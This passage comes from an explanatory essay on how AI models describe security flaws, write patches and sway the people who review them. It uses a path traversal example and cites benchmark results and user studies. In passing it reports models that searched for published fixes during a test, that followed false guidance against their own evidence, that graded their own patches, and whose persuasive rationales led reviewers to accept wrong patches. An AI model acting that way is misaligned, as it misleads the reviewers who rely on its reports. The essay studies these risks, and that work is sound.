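| Root cause | Nothing checks where the joined path leads | Add the missing check and repeat the attack |
| Attack path and preconditions | Anyone who can request a download chooses `name` | Trace `name` back to the visitor's request |
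| Severity | High, because the readable files include passwords | Find out what the server can read and who can reach it |
| Whether the flaw is real | A request for `../config.ini` returns the file | Send the request |

The weakness type usually comes from the CWE catalogue, which is a hierarchy. CWE-22 (path traversal) has narrower entries for relative paths, such as those with `../` (CWE-23), and for absolute paths, which start at the top of the file system (CWE-36). Two descriptions of the same flaw can therefore give different CWE numbers and both be right, so a grader has to decide whether the broader entry is specific enough.

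### A wrong claim that leaves a route open

Suppose a model describes the download flaw with the right type and location but adds this sentence about the attack:

> An attacker can leave the upload folder only by putting `../` in the name.

A repair agent working from that sentence might return this patch:

```diff
 def read_upload(name):
+    if "../" in name:
+        raise PermissionError(name)
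     path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
     return open(path, "rb").read()
```

Both of the project's tests still pass. But when Python's `os.path.join` is given an absolute path, it discards everything before it, so a visitor who requests `/srv/app/config.ini` still gets the configuration file.

The description's mistake is the word "only". A grader who checked the type and location would give the description full marks, as would one who checked for a working attack, because `../` did work on the old code. A reviewer who compared the patch with the description would find that the patch blocks exactly the attack described. The patch with the separator stops both requests because it resolves the path before checking where it leads.

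### Type, location and cause

Models are most accurate when describing a vulnerability's type, location and cause. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave four inexpensive models functions with known vulnerabilities from C, C++ and Python projects. Each model had to explain the flaw's location, type and cause, and then say whether the function was vulnerable.

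One practitioner graded the explanations for 251 functions against the public record of each vulnerability. An explanation got two points for correctness if it got the vulnerability's type, location and root cause right, one if it got the type right but the location wrong or the cause incomplete, and none if it got the type wrong or was fundamentally mistaken. Explanations that also included an attack path or repair advice got two points on a separate completeness score.

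| Model | Vulnerable functions detected | Full marks for correctness | Full marks for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 96.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.6% |

Of the 986 explanations graded across the four models, 928 had the right type, location and cause. Another 21 had the right type but a wrong location or an incomplete cause, and 37 scored zero. When a model identified the type of weakness, it nearly always got the location and cause right.

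These scores overstate how well the weaker models perform. GPT-4.1 Mini classified about 24% of the vulnerable functions as safe, but only 7% of its graded explanations got zero for correctness. An explanation of why vulnerable code is safe should score zero, so the sample must have left out most of the functions that the model missed. This fits the stated aim of grading explanations "for the detected vulnerabilities". If the graded explanations all concern detected flaws, GPT-4.1 Mini both found and fully described about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 91%.

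The models also saw only one function when they wrote the graded explanations, although Lira and colleagues had picked vulnerabilities in functions that interact with others. In their example from libgit2, a library for the version control system Git, one function could report success while returning an empty pointer, and the function that called it used the pointer without checking. Neither function looks clearly wrong without the other. A developer could also fix either one, so which function counts as the vulnerability's location is a matter of choice.

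The high scores suggest that most of the flaws in the collection are recognisable from a single function, or that the models remembered them. Lira and colleagues say they cannot rule out memorisation, since the vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. Showing the models more code did not improve detection. On the 237 functions with both versions of the prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini found 74% of the flaws when it saw the function alone and 54% when it also saw the functions it called. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate hardly changed. A repair agent in a real project has to read many functions, so a weaker model's descriptions might be worse there than the table suggests.

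### Attack path and severity

Lira and colleagues' completeness score is a weak measure of how well an explanation covers the attack path, because an explanation could get full marks by including either an attack path or repair advice. Gemini 3 Flash lost a point for completeness in 17% of its evaluations, even though it usually got the flaw right. The rubric also gives credit for an attack path whether or not it is the only one, so the sentence about `../` would have earned full marks.

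The rubric does not cover severity, which depends on facts that may not be in the code, such as who can reach the server and which files it can read. CodeQL gives its path rule the same score of 7.5 for a public website and for an internal tool with three users. A model that sees only `read_upload` has no better basis for a score, and can at most say what the severity depends on. Reviewers deciding how urgently to merge a fix should therefore treat a machine-written severity rating as a guess unless the description includes facts about the deployment.

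### Whether the flaw is real

Suppose the download page offered a fixed menu of files and the code calling `read_upload` refused any other name. A description could then give the right weakness type, line and missing check, and still be wrong because nobody could carry out the attack. The reviewer would spend time on an unnecessary patch that could still break something.

In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) describe SAFE, an extension for a Java programming environment. SAFE has GPT-4o explain the cause, consequences and remedy of a scanner's alert at a level that suits the programmer's experience. Four people who train developers in software security rated its explanations of a few alerts about path traversal, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (an attack that plants a script in a web page). The code came from the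 OWASP Benchmark, a suite of more than 2,000 small Java test cases.

The trainers rated 90% of the explanations good or very good for accuracy. About a third of the relevance ratings were poor, partly because the versions for different levels of experience overlapped, and the trainers found some explanations wordy or hard to follow.

Accuracy in this study meant that an explanation captured the meaning of the scanner's warning and of the code, so an explanation that faithfully elaborates a false alarm can count as accurate. When Johnson and colleagues read the explanations, they found that the text implied a vulnerability even where the alert was false. The prompt encouraged this because its instruction to "explain the vulnerability detected in the code snippet" assumed that a vulnerability existed. They suggest having the model validate each alert first.

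In a separate test on the OWASP Benchmark, GPT-4o was a poor judge of whether code was vulnerable. It found every vulnerable case, but only 59% of the cases it flagged were vulnerable. If about half of the cases are safe, it flagged roughly 70% of the safe ones. GPT-5 did better, finding 98% of the vulnerable cases, and 78% of the cases it flagged were vulnerable.

Models do much worse on code written to look dangerous. Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested 12 models on the Deception Benchmark, which it introduces in *The state of AI for security*. About half of the samples are vulnerable. The rest contain a suspicious pattern and something that makes it harmless, such as a database query that includes user input but passes it in a safe form. Each model had one attempt to classify a sample, without running anything. One prompt asked directly for a verdict, and a stricter one demanded proof that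 an exploit would work.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct prompt | Flaws missed, direct prompt | Safe code flagged, proof demanded | Flaws missed, proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best grades in Lira and colleagues' study, but here it called nearly all of the safe code vulnerable. The two results are compatible because Lira and colleagues' functions were all vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have detected every one. The 93.6% applies to descriptions of real flaws and doesn't measure how often the model would describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

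On the Deception Benchmark, when Claude Haiku 4.5 with the direct prompt judges code vulnerable, the chance that it really is rises only from 50% to 52%. For Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, the chance rises to about 70%. Requiring proof reduces false alarms but makes every model miss more real flaws. A working exploit, unlike a model's argument that one exists, would settle whether the code is vulnerable.

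AWS deliberately kept only generated samples that leading models did poorly on, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary code should be lower. AWS also says that it did not test systems that check their findings in several steps, as many repair tools do. Some samples, however, resemble a common real situation in which whether the same code is vulnerable depends on its surroundings. For example, a network rule may block the server request that an attack needs. The models did even worse on these samples, flagging the code despite the rule.

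### Why the grades differ so much

Including safe code makes the biggest difference, but the origin of the code matters too. Models can draw on memory of public vulnerabilities, and test suites can contain other clues to the answer. Johnson and colleagues renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, which doesn't affect whether the code is vulnerable. GPT-4o's precision fell from 59% to 53%, and most of the other leading models also did worse, so some apparently relied on the names. The synthetic samples in the Deception Benchmark avoid both problems but overrepresent difficult cases. A flaw in a private project is probably somewhere between these samples and the public code in difficulty.

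A language model that grades explanations can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. In *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain nearly 50,000 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code, with the known weakness type and similar information in the prompt. They then trained smaller open models on these explanations and called the system LLMVulExp. A language model graded the results for accuracy, clarity and actionability, and experts checked some of the output by hand.

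GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the reported score of over 90% measures how well it detects vulnerabilities, not how well it explains them. The grading scheme has a more lasting weakness. The sentence about `../` is clear and a developer can act on it, so it would do well on two of the three criteria despite being false. A model used as the grader might also score it well on accuracy, since `../` is the best-known path traversal method and absolute paths are easier to forget.

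Human grading only partly solves the problem. Lira and colleagues relied on a single grader, and the four trainers in the SAFE study judged only a handful of alerts. The trainers also rated the explanations without using them to make decisions, so their scores can't replace studies of people working with alert explanations. Still, the graders in both studies could check each explanation against the code and some outside evidence about the flaw. A reviewer who has only the description and the patch has less evidence to check the description against.

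### From a wrong description to a wrong patch

In August 2026, Keith Hoodlet, Axel Mierczuk and Spencer Michaels of Off-by-1 Labs, a research group at 1Password, published an experiment on how the information a model receives affects its patches. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reported that the models succeeded 65% of the time with proper guidance and 15.2% of the time with incorrect guidance. 1Password's account now gives a much smaller gap.

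1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI (a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs) and Google's Gemini CLI. Fixing each one required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The vulnerabilities had been disclosed so recently that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

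For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts that varied in how much information they gave the model and whether that information was true. Each model tried each prompt 20 times in each of three environments, producing 540 patches for each combination of model and vulnerability and 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model had searched for the published fix.

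The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% removed the vulnerability without other damage. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

According to the current version of the article, 31% of fixes were clean with guidance that the researchers had carefully checked, and 15% were clean with incorrect information about the root cause or the direction of the fix. The article refers to updates dated 26 October 2026 but doesn't explain the drop from 65% to 31%. HeadTopics' Japanese report, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, breaks the results down differently. It reports that 24.7% of fixes were clean when the prompt said nothing about how to fix the flaw, and 7.4% when it contained a plausible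 but wrong proposal.

HeadTopics also reports that some models kept following the wrong instructions even after their own commands returned information that contradicted them. It says others closed only the path that the supplied exploit used and missed a neighbouring path to the same flaw. CyberScoop quotes a similar finding from the paper, that the models often "addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths".

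In the Spring AI vulnerability, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions, which let an attacker run commands. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which stopped only the attack they had seen. The proper fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. The `../` patch has the same flaw because it filters one dangerous input and leaves the code that makes the input dangerous. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability, including some counted as clean, were fragile in this way.

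The grading of these patches has drawn strong criticism. flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points to figures in the original paper. Claude and GPT-5.5 graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time. They also treated the maintainers' published fix as correct. In the Linux case, that fix contained a small counting error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced the error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of those. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper overlooked earlier research, and reports that the security firm Trail of Bits also called the benchmark misleading. Both critics were writing about the original paper.

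Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink the gap between correct and incorrect guidance, so a bad grader does not by itself explain it. But the mistakes may not have been random. Guidance that points towards the maintainers' fix produces patches that look like the graders' answer key, and a grader may pass these too easily. According to the blog post, a gap of 50 points would remain even if the grader were wrong one time in three, but that argument is weaker for the current gap of 16 points. The direction of the effect is still believable, particularly since the models followed false instructions against their own evidence, but its size is uncertain.

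The experiment also differs from everyday repair. Someone at 1Password deliberately wrote the false guidance, whereas a model describing a flaw may make subtler errors or hedge its claims. Some of the guidance proposed a fix, which a vulnerability description need not do. The researchers also chose vulnerabilities that are hard to repair. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a test of five models on 20 real vulnerabilities, the best model fixed half of them. Five of that test's security checks had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one, and correcting the checks raised the models' success rates by three to seven points.

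Based on 1Password's current figures, an AI-generated fix has an estimated 26% chance of being clean. If a reviewer learns that the model worked from a correct account of the flaw, that estimate rises only to 31%. If the reviewer learns that the account was wrong, it falls to 15%. So even when the account is correct, there is about a two-in-three chance that something is wrong with the code.

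## Telling better judgment from greater willingness to accept

A wrong patch does harm once a reviewer accepts it, so an explanation should be judged by how it affects reviewers' decisions. It helps if it makes reviewers better at telling correct patches from wrong ones (discrimination), but not if it only makes them more willing to accept patches in general (acceptance bias). The usual measures of a review tool don't separate these effects.

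### A hundred patches

Suppose reviewers judge 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones, or 42 correct patches and 12 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% and 50%, or 51 correct patches and 20 wrong ones.

The summary figures look encouraging even though more wrong patches reach the product. The share of right decisions rises from 70% to 71%, because nine more correct patches are accepted and only eight more wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 54% to 71%. The number of wrong patches in the product rises from 12 to 20, and their share of all merged patches rises from 22% to 28%.

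Review time is also an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer can finish sooner either when the explanation points to the line that matters or when the reviewer stops checking the code.

People can even judge answers less accurately when they find an explanation helpful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged whether a model's answers to hard science and maths problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering. When they called the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Unhelpful traces mostly came with wrong answers, so a rating of "unhelpful" was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than a rating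 of "helpful".

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It treats a reviewer's impression of a patch as a number and assumes that the reviewer accepts whenever the number exceeds a threshold. Correct patches give higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the standard formulas:

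```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))
```

H is the hit rate, the share of correct patches that reviewers accept, and F is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.3) is −0.52. A d′ of 0 means reviewers accept correct and wrong patches equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting.

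Without explanations, d′ is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 (summed before rounding) and c is 0. With explanations, d′ is 1.04 − 0 = 1.04 and c is −½ × 1.04 = −0.52. The reviewers have lowered their threshold for accepting patches but are no better at telling them apart.

Now suppose a different kind of explanation leads them to accept 80% of the correct patches and 20% of the wrong ones:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
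|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted, of 60 | 42 | 51 | 48 |
| Wrong patches accepted, of 40 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| All patches accepted | 54 | 71 | 56 |
| Right decisions | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |

Because the helpful explanation hardly changes the acceptance rate, a company that judged explanations by how many fixes customers merged would choose the persuasive one.

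The formulas assume that reviewers' impressions of correct and wrong patches vary by the same amount. If they don't, a change in threshold alone can shift d′ slightly, so a small difference in d′ doesn't show that judgment has changed. Studies need to report both d′ and the threshold, because an explanation can improve discrimination and still lower the threshold so far that reviewers accept more wrong patches.

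### What a wrong merge costs

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. When a reviewer rejects a good security fix, the vulnerability remains, but the alert stays open and somebody can try again. When a reviewer merges a wrong fix, the project usually closes the alert and stops looking for a fix.

Suppose rejecting a good fix does 1 unit of harm and merging a wrong one does 10. In the example, reviewers without explanations reject 18 good fixes and merge 12 wrong ones, for a total harm of 18 + 120 = 138. Persuasive explanations raise the total to 209, and helpful ones reduce it to 92. Persuasive explanations are worse than none once a wrong merge does more than 1.125 times as much harm as a rejected good fix, because they prevent nine rejections of good fixes but add eight wrong merges.

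Rejecting all 100 patches unread would cost only 60, less than any of the three. With a share p of correct patches and a wrong merge that costs W times as much as a rejected good fix, the cheapest criterion is:

```
c* = ln( W × (1 − p) / p ) / d′
```

For the reviewers without explanations, this gives a best criterion of about 1.8. They would accept only one correct patch in ten and one wrong patch in a hundred, at a cost of 58, so their judgment would be of almost no use. With the helpful explanations, the best criterion is about 1.1 and the cost falls to 47. When mistakes are this costly, an explanation has to improve discrimination to help much, and a persuasive one moves the threshold in the wrong direction by making reviewers more willing to accept.

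The share of correct patches matters just as much. If 90 of the 100 patches were correct, the persuasive explanations would raise the share of right decisions from 70% to about 82%. If only 26 were correct, as in 1Password's experiment, the share of right decisions would fall to 59%, even though the reviewers behave the same way in both cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that a readiness to accept AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate. A trial on a tool's easiest fixes can therefore make explanations seem to improve reviewers' judgment when they only make reviewers more willing to accept patches.

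### Advice that is cheap to check

Researchers who study how people use AI advice faced this problem before language models could explain patches. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and stated its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation. For the reviews, it was a set of highlighted words. For the LSAT, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each recommended answer, including the wrong ones, much as a repair agent writes a rationale for a wrong patch.

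Explanations of the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT. The two effects nearly cancelled out. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% with an explanation added. On book reviews, explanations also helped when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. Participants preferred highlights chosen by a person to those chosen by an algorithm, but didn't make better decisions with them.

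Fok and Weld, two of the researchers on that study, later proposed a reason for such results. Their 2023 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the advice. Their example is an AI that answers whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive offers no such check, because a review can contain all those words and still be negative.

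Fok and Weld list 29 earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three others, but confidence scores or recommendations alone were enough to produce the gain. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed a check when the results were already known.

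Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the related theory that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. The study used 731 people and mazes of three sizes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

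On small and medium mazes, highlighting a route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, it reduced wrong acceptances and raised accuracy, because following the route was easier than solving the maze alone. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the highlight changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

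The failure of the written route is relevant to patches because a reviewer has to match each sentence of a rationale to the code, just as a reader had to match each word of the route to the maze.

### Newer experiments with language models

Results with explanations from language models are mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. GPT-4o gave them predictions and, for some participants, an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Explanations led people to follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this, since no explanation can show that a particular student will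 pass.

Palod and colleagues conclude from their experiment that only explanations arguing both for and against the answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates they report don't support the word "only". The last two columns of this table are calculated from those rates.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
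|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Every kind of explanation raised d′, and the full trace raised it as much as the two-sided text. The two-sided text stands out because it left the criterion unchanged, so people accepted fewer wrong answers. The one-sided argument raised d′ somewhat but also made people more willing to accept answers, and they accepted more wrong ones than with no explanation. With 25 people judging eight answers in each group, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.18, so much of even the largest gain could be due to chance.

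*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clearer case of help. On LSAT questions, explanations from a language model raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2% and the share of wrong predictions that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. If the explanations had only made people more willing to accept predictions, the second figure would have fallen. People can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle, which fits the theory, but Bansal and colleagues found no gain on the same kind of question, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

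Better models may make the remaining errors harder to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's justifications let readers judge its answers. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, because otherwise a reader who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90%. It also gave equal weight to answers that readers had judged correctly and incorrectly without the justification. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because the justifications for their wrong answers were more convincing.

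In one study, adding outside information to justifications reliably helped readers, but rewriting them in a clearer style did not. For maths problems, the researchers compared an answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they marked claims that a stronger model had found to be false. Most of the readers were language models. In a small test with 19 students, justifications lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%. The tasks did not include code.

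Sources can serve the same purpose as these markings. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), sources that people could verify also helped them rely on right answers.

### From mazes to code

Code review meets some of the conditions for a useful explanation. Checking an unfamiliar patch without help is hard, as solving the largest maze was, so an explanation could save the reviewer effort. The reviewer can also test the patch by running the program, which isn't possible with a prediction about a student's future. Fok and Weld treat faithfulness as unimportant for a single decision if the person can verify the advice, and a reviewer can verify patches as simple as the one to `page_count`.

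The condition most likely to fail is that the explanation makes the error visible, as a maze route does when it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong route to contain an illegal step, but the rationale for the prefix patch matches the diff at every step, and the error is in its conclusion about all possible requests. Fok and Weld expect a similar difficulty if the AI has to name the nearest of three exits. Drawing the route to one exit would not help much, because the person also needs to see the routes to the other two. For the download fix, a request for a file in `uploads_private` is enough to prove the prefix patch wrong, but testing any one request can't prove that the other patch is right.

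Reviewers also need enough information to recognise a correct fix. A reviewer who doesn't know whether PHP accepts `range(9.9, '0')` on purpose can understand an explanation of the patch and still be unable to judge whether the patch is correct.

Participants in these experiments mostly had to accept or reject an answer on the spot, whereas a maintainer can run the code or ask for a test. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not verify, so their results are most relevant to a maintainer who reads the explanation and runs nothing. People checked the mazes more carefully when a correct answer paid 50 cents. A maintainer has to do the work of checking immediately, but may not learn for years that a patch was wrong.

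## Experiments that compare reviewing with and without explanations

An experiment can separate discrimination from acceptance bias by showing the same patches, some of them wrong, to some people with an explanation and to others without. Researchers have seldom done this. The closest study, from 2023, had 20 participants.

### A debugging log as an explanation

Kang and colleagues ran that study on AutoSD, short for Automated Scientific Debugging. The tool follows a method that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller recommends to programmers, who keep a log of each guess about a bug and of what happened when they tested it. AutoSD gives a language model a description of the method, the faulty function, the failing test, the error message and any bug report. The model then works through up to three rounds of five steps. For the page-count function, which loses a partly filled last page, an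 invented log might look like this:

| Step | Who supplies it | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Model | `n // size` rounds down and loses the last page | Adding `size - 1` before dividing repairs it |
| Prediction | Model | With 25 items at ten per page, the expression gives 2 | The failing test will pass |
| Experiment | Model | Stop at the `return` line and print `n // size` | Replace the expression and run the test |
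| Observation | Debugger | 2 | No exception |
| Conclusion | Model | Supported | Supported, debugging done |

The model may also conclude that the result contradicts its hypothesis, or that the experiment failed and was inconclusive. After the last round, AutoSD removes the rejected hypotheses from the prompt, because this led to better repairs, and then requests the repaired function. The reviewer can still read the rejected hypotheses.

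The observation is the only step that doesn't come from the model. To test its importance, Kang and colleagues let the model make up the debugger's output on 200 short Python functions, each with one planted fault. The share of runs that produced a plausible patch fell from 73% to 63%. The model's signal that it had finished debugging also stopped being useful. Runs that ended with this signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to produce a plausible patch when the observations were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented. A log with invented values has the same five headings and reads the same way, so a reviewer could not tell it from a real one without repeating an experiment.

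Real values don't guarantee a correct patch either. If the second round had tried the wrong patch, `n // size + 1`, it would have passed the project's test. The debugger would again have reported no exception, and the log would have ended with the same conclusion, even though every observation in it was true. Among bugs for which AutoSD found a plausible patch, it found a correct one for 89% of those where the model signalled that it had finished and for 82% of the others. The signal helps only a little to distinguish correct patches from merely plausible ones.

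### Twenty people and twelve patches

For the experiment, Kang and colleagues picked 12 bugs at random from those where AutoSD's patch made the failing test pass. Six came from the functions with planted faults and six from real Python projects. Four of the 12 patches were wrong, two from each source.

The participants were eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers with three to ten years of experience. Each judged six patches, two of them wrong, in 30 to 40 minutes. They saw the faulty code, the failing test and the patch, and for three randomly chosen patches they also saw AutoSD's log. The log was shown as a list of headings, one per hypothesis, coloured green if the model had marked the hypothesis as supported, red if rejected and yellow if undecided. Clicking on a heading opened the full entry. Participants then answered whether the patch was correct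 ("yes", "no" or "unsure") and gave a short reason.

Explanations raised accuracy on seven of the twelve patches, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on three. Review time did not differ significantly. The abstract covers only the real bugs, where accuracy rose on five of six patches. On the planted faults, it rose on two of six.

Accuracy rose on both of the wrong patches for real bugs, which is the best evidence that the logs did more than make people readier to accept patches. In one case, the model's hypothesis was that the program appended items in the wrong order, and it set a breakpoint at a line that the test never reached. Its output then began to suggest that the test was at fault. None of its hypotheses held up, and the patch had little to do with them. Only 16% of the people who saw this log called it helpful, but it improved their accuracy by showing how weak the basis for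 the patch was. A rationale written after the patch would probably have left out the failed attempts.

One of the two drops was on a planted fault. The people who got it wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny, so the patch was presumably incorrect, although Kang and colleagues do not say so. The other was on a correct patch for a real bug, where the log made people more cautious and they said they needed more information. That mistake would do little harm in a real project, because the reviewer would ask for the information and merge the patch a little later.

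### How much five judgments can tell

The 20 participants were split over two sets of patches, so about ten people judged each patch, roughly five with the log and five without. The published ratings fit this estimate, since 16% is one person in six, and the 75% who liked another log would be three in four. One different answer would therefore change a group's accuracy on a patch by about 20 percentage points. Even a gap between four of five people being right with the log and one of five without it would turn up by chance about one time in five.

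The overall count is not much stronger evidence. If the logs had no effect and each of the nine changes were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The four wrong patches together received about 40 judgments, half of them with a log, so acceptance rates would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to stand out from chance. Kang and colleagues chart accuracy for each patch but do not total the wrong patches separately, so they report no acceptance rate for wrong patches, which is needed to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

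The results are encouraging because accuracy rose on some wrong patches as well as on correct ones, but they are too limited to show how often a log would save a reviewer from a mistake and how often it would mislead one. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, and its failures may have been easier to see than those of current models.

More than half of the 14 students were satisfied with AutoSD, and ten said they missed the logs when they had none. Some formed their own view of the patch and then compared it with the log, while others read the log first to find out where to look. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied, although half of them considered explanations important in a repair tool. The professionals found the logs wordy and wanted a connection to the specification, or to what they called "business logic". They said that without it they had to verify the log rigorously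 and still gained little. Their complaint applies to the page-count example, where the debugger can show that the expression gives 2, but only the specification determines the correct result for 20 items.

### Advice that was never wrong

A larger experiment concerns a model that reviews code rather than one that repairs it. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people nine real pull requests from a collection of algorithms in Python. The project had merged four and rejected five. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one, and every participant worked with three versions of its advice, each on three pull requests:

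| What accompanied the diff | Decisions that agreed with GPT-4o | Trust, out of 5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68 of 102 (67%) | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 91 of 102 (89%) | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus explanations attached to lines of the diff | 79 of 102 (77%) | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

The review comments significantly increased agreement compared with the bare recommendation, and the fullest version significantly increased trust. The other differences in agreement and trust, and all differences in time, could be due to chance. People trusted the fullest explanations most but followed the shorter ones most often.

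GPT-4o's recommendation matched the project's own decision in all nine cases, so participants who agreed with it were always right. It is therefore unclear from the 89% whether the comments improved people's judgment or only made them more likely to follow the model. If people followed wrong advice just as readily, the comments would raise the share of wrong recommendations they followed from 67% to 89%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose an experiment that also includes flawed recommendations.

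They suggest that fuller explanations give reviewers more to object to. Some of the participants' written reasons support this, as all the remarks that doubted the model's reasoning came from the version with the most text. One participant found the argument plausible but thought that GPT-4o's conclusion contradicted it, and so accepted a change that the model had recommended rejecting. The model's advice was always correct by the experiment's standard, so this and every other disagreement counted as a mistake. Questioning the advice in this way might catch errors if the advice were sometimes wrong, but the experiment didn't test that.

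The standard is loose, because projects also reject working code. Participants gave readability as their reason most often, which suggests that many were judging style. An assignment error also made some pull requests appear more often with one kind of advice than with another, so part of the difference may come from the pull requests themselves. The study recruited participants through the website Prolific, and about half described themselves as developers.

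### Judging generated assertions

In the study with the largest sample, people judged assertions instead of patches. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to check a function's result, and a language model can write them from a description of what the function should do. Reviewing an assertion is similar to reviewing a small fix because in both cases the reader compares a short piece of generated code with the intended behaviour.

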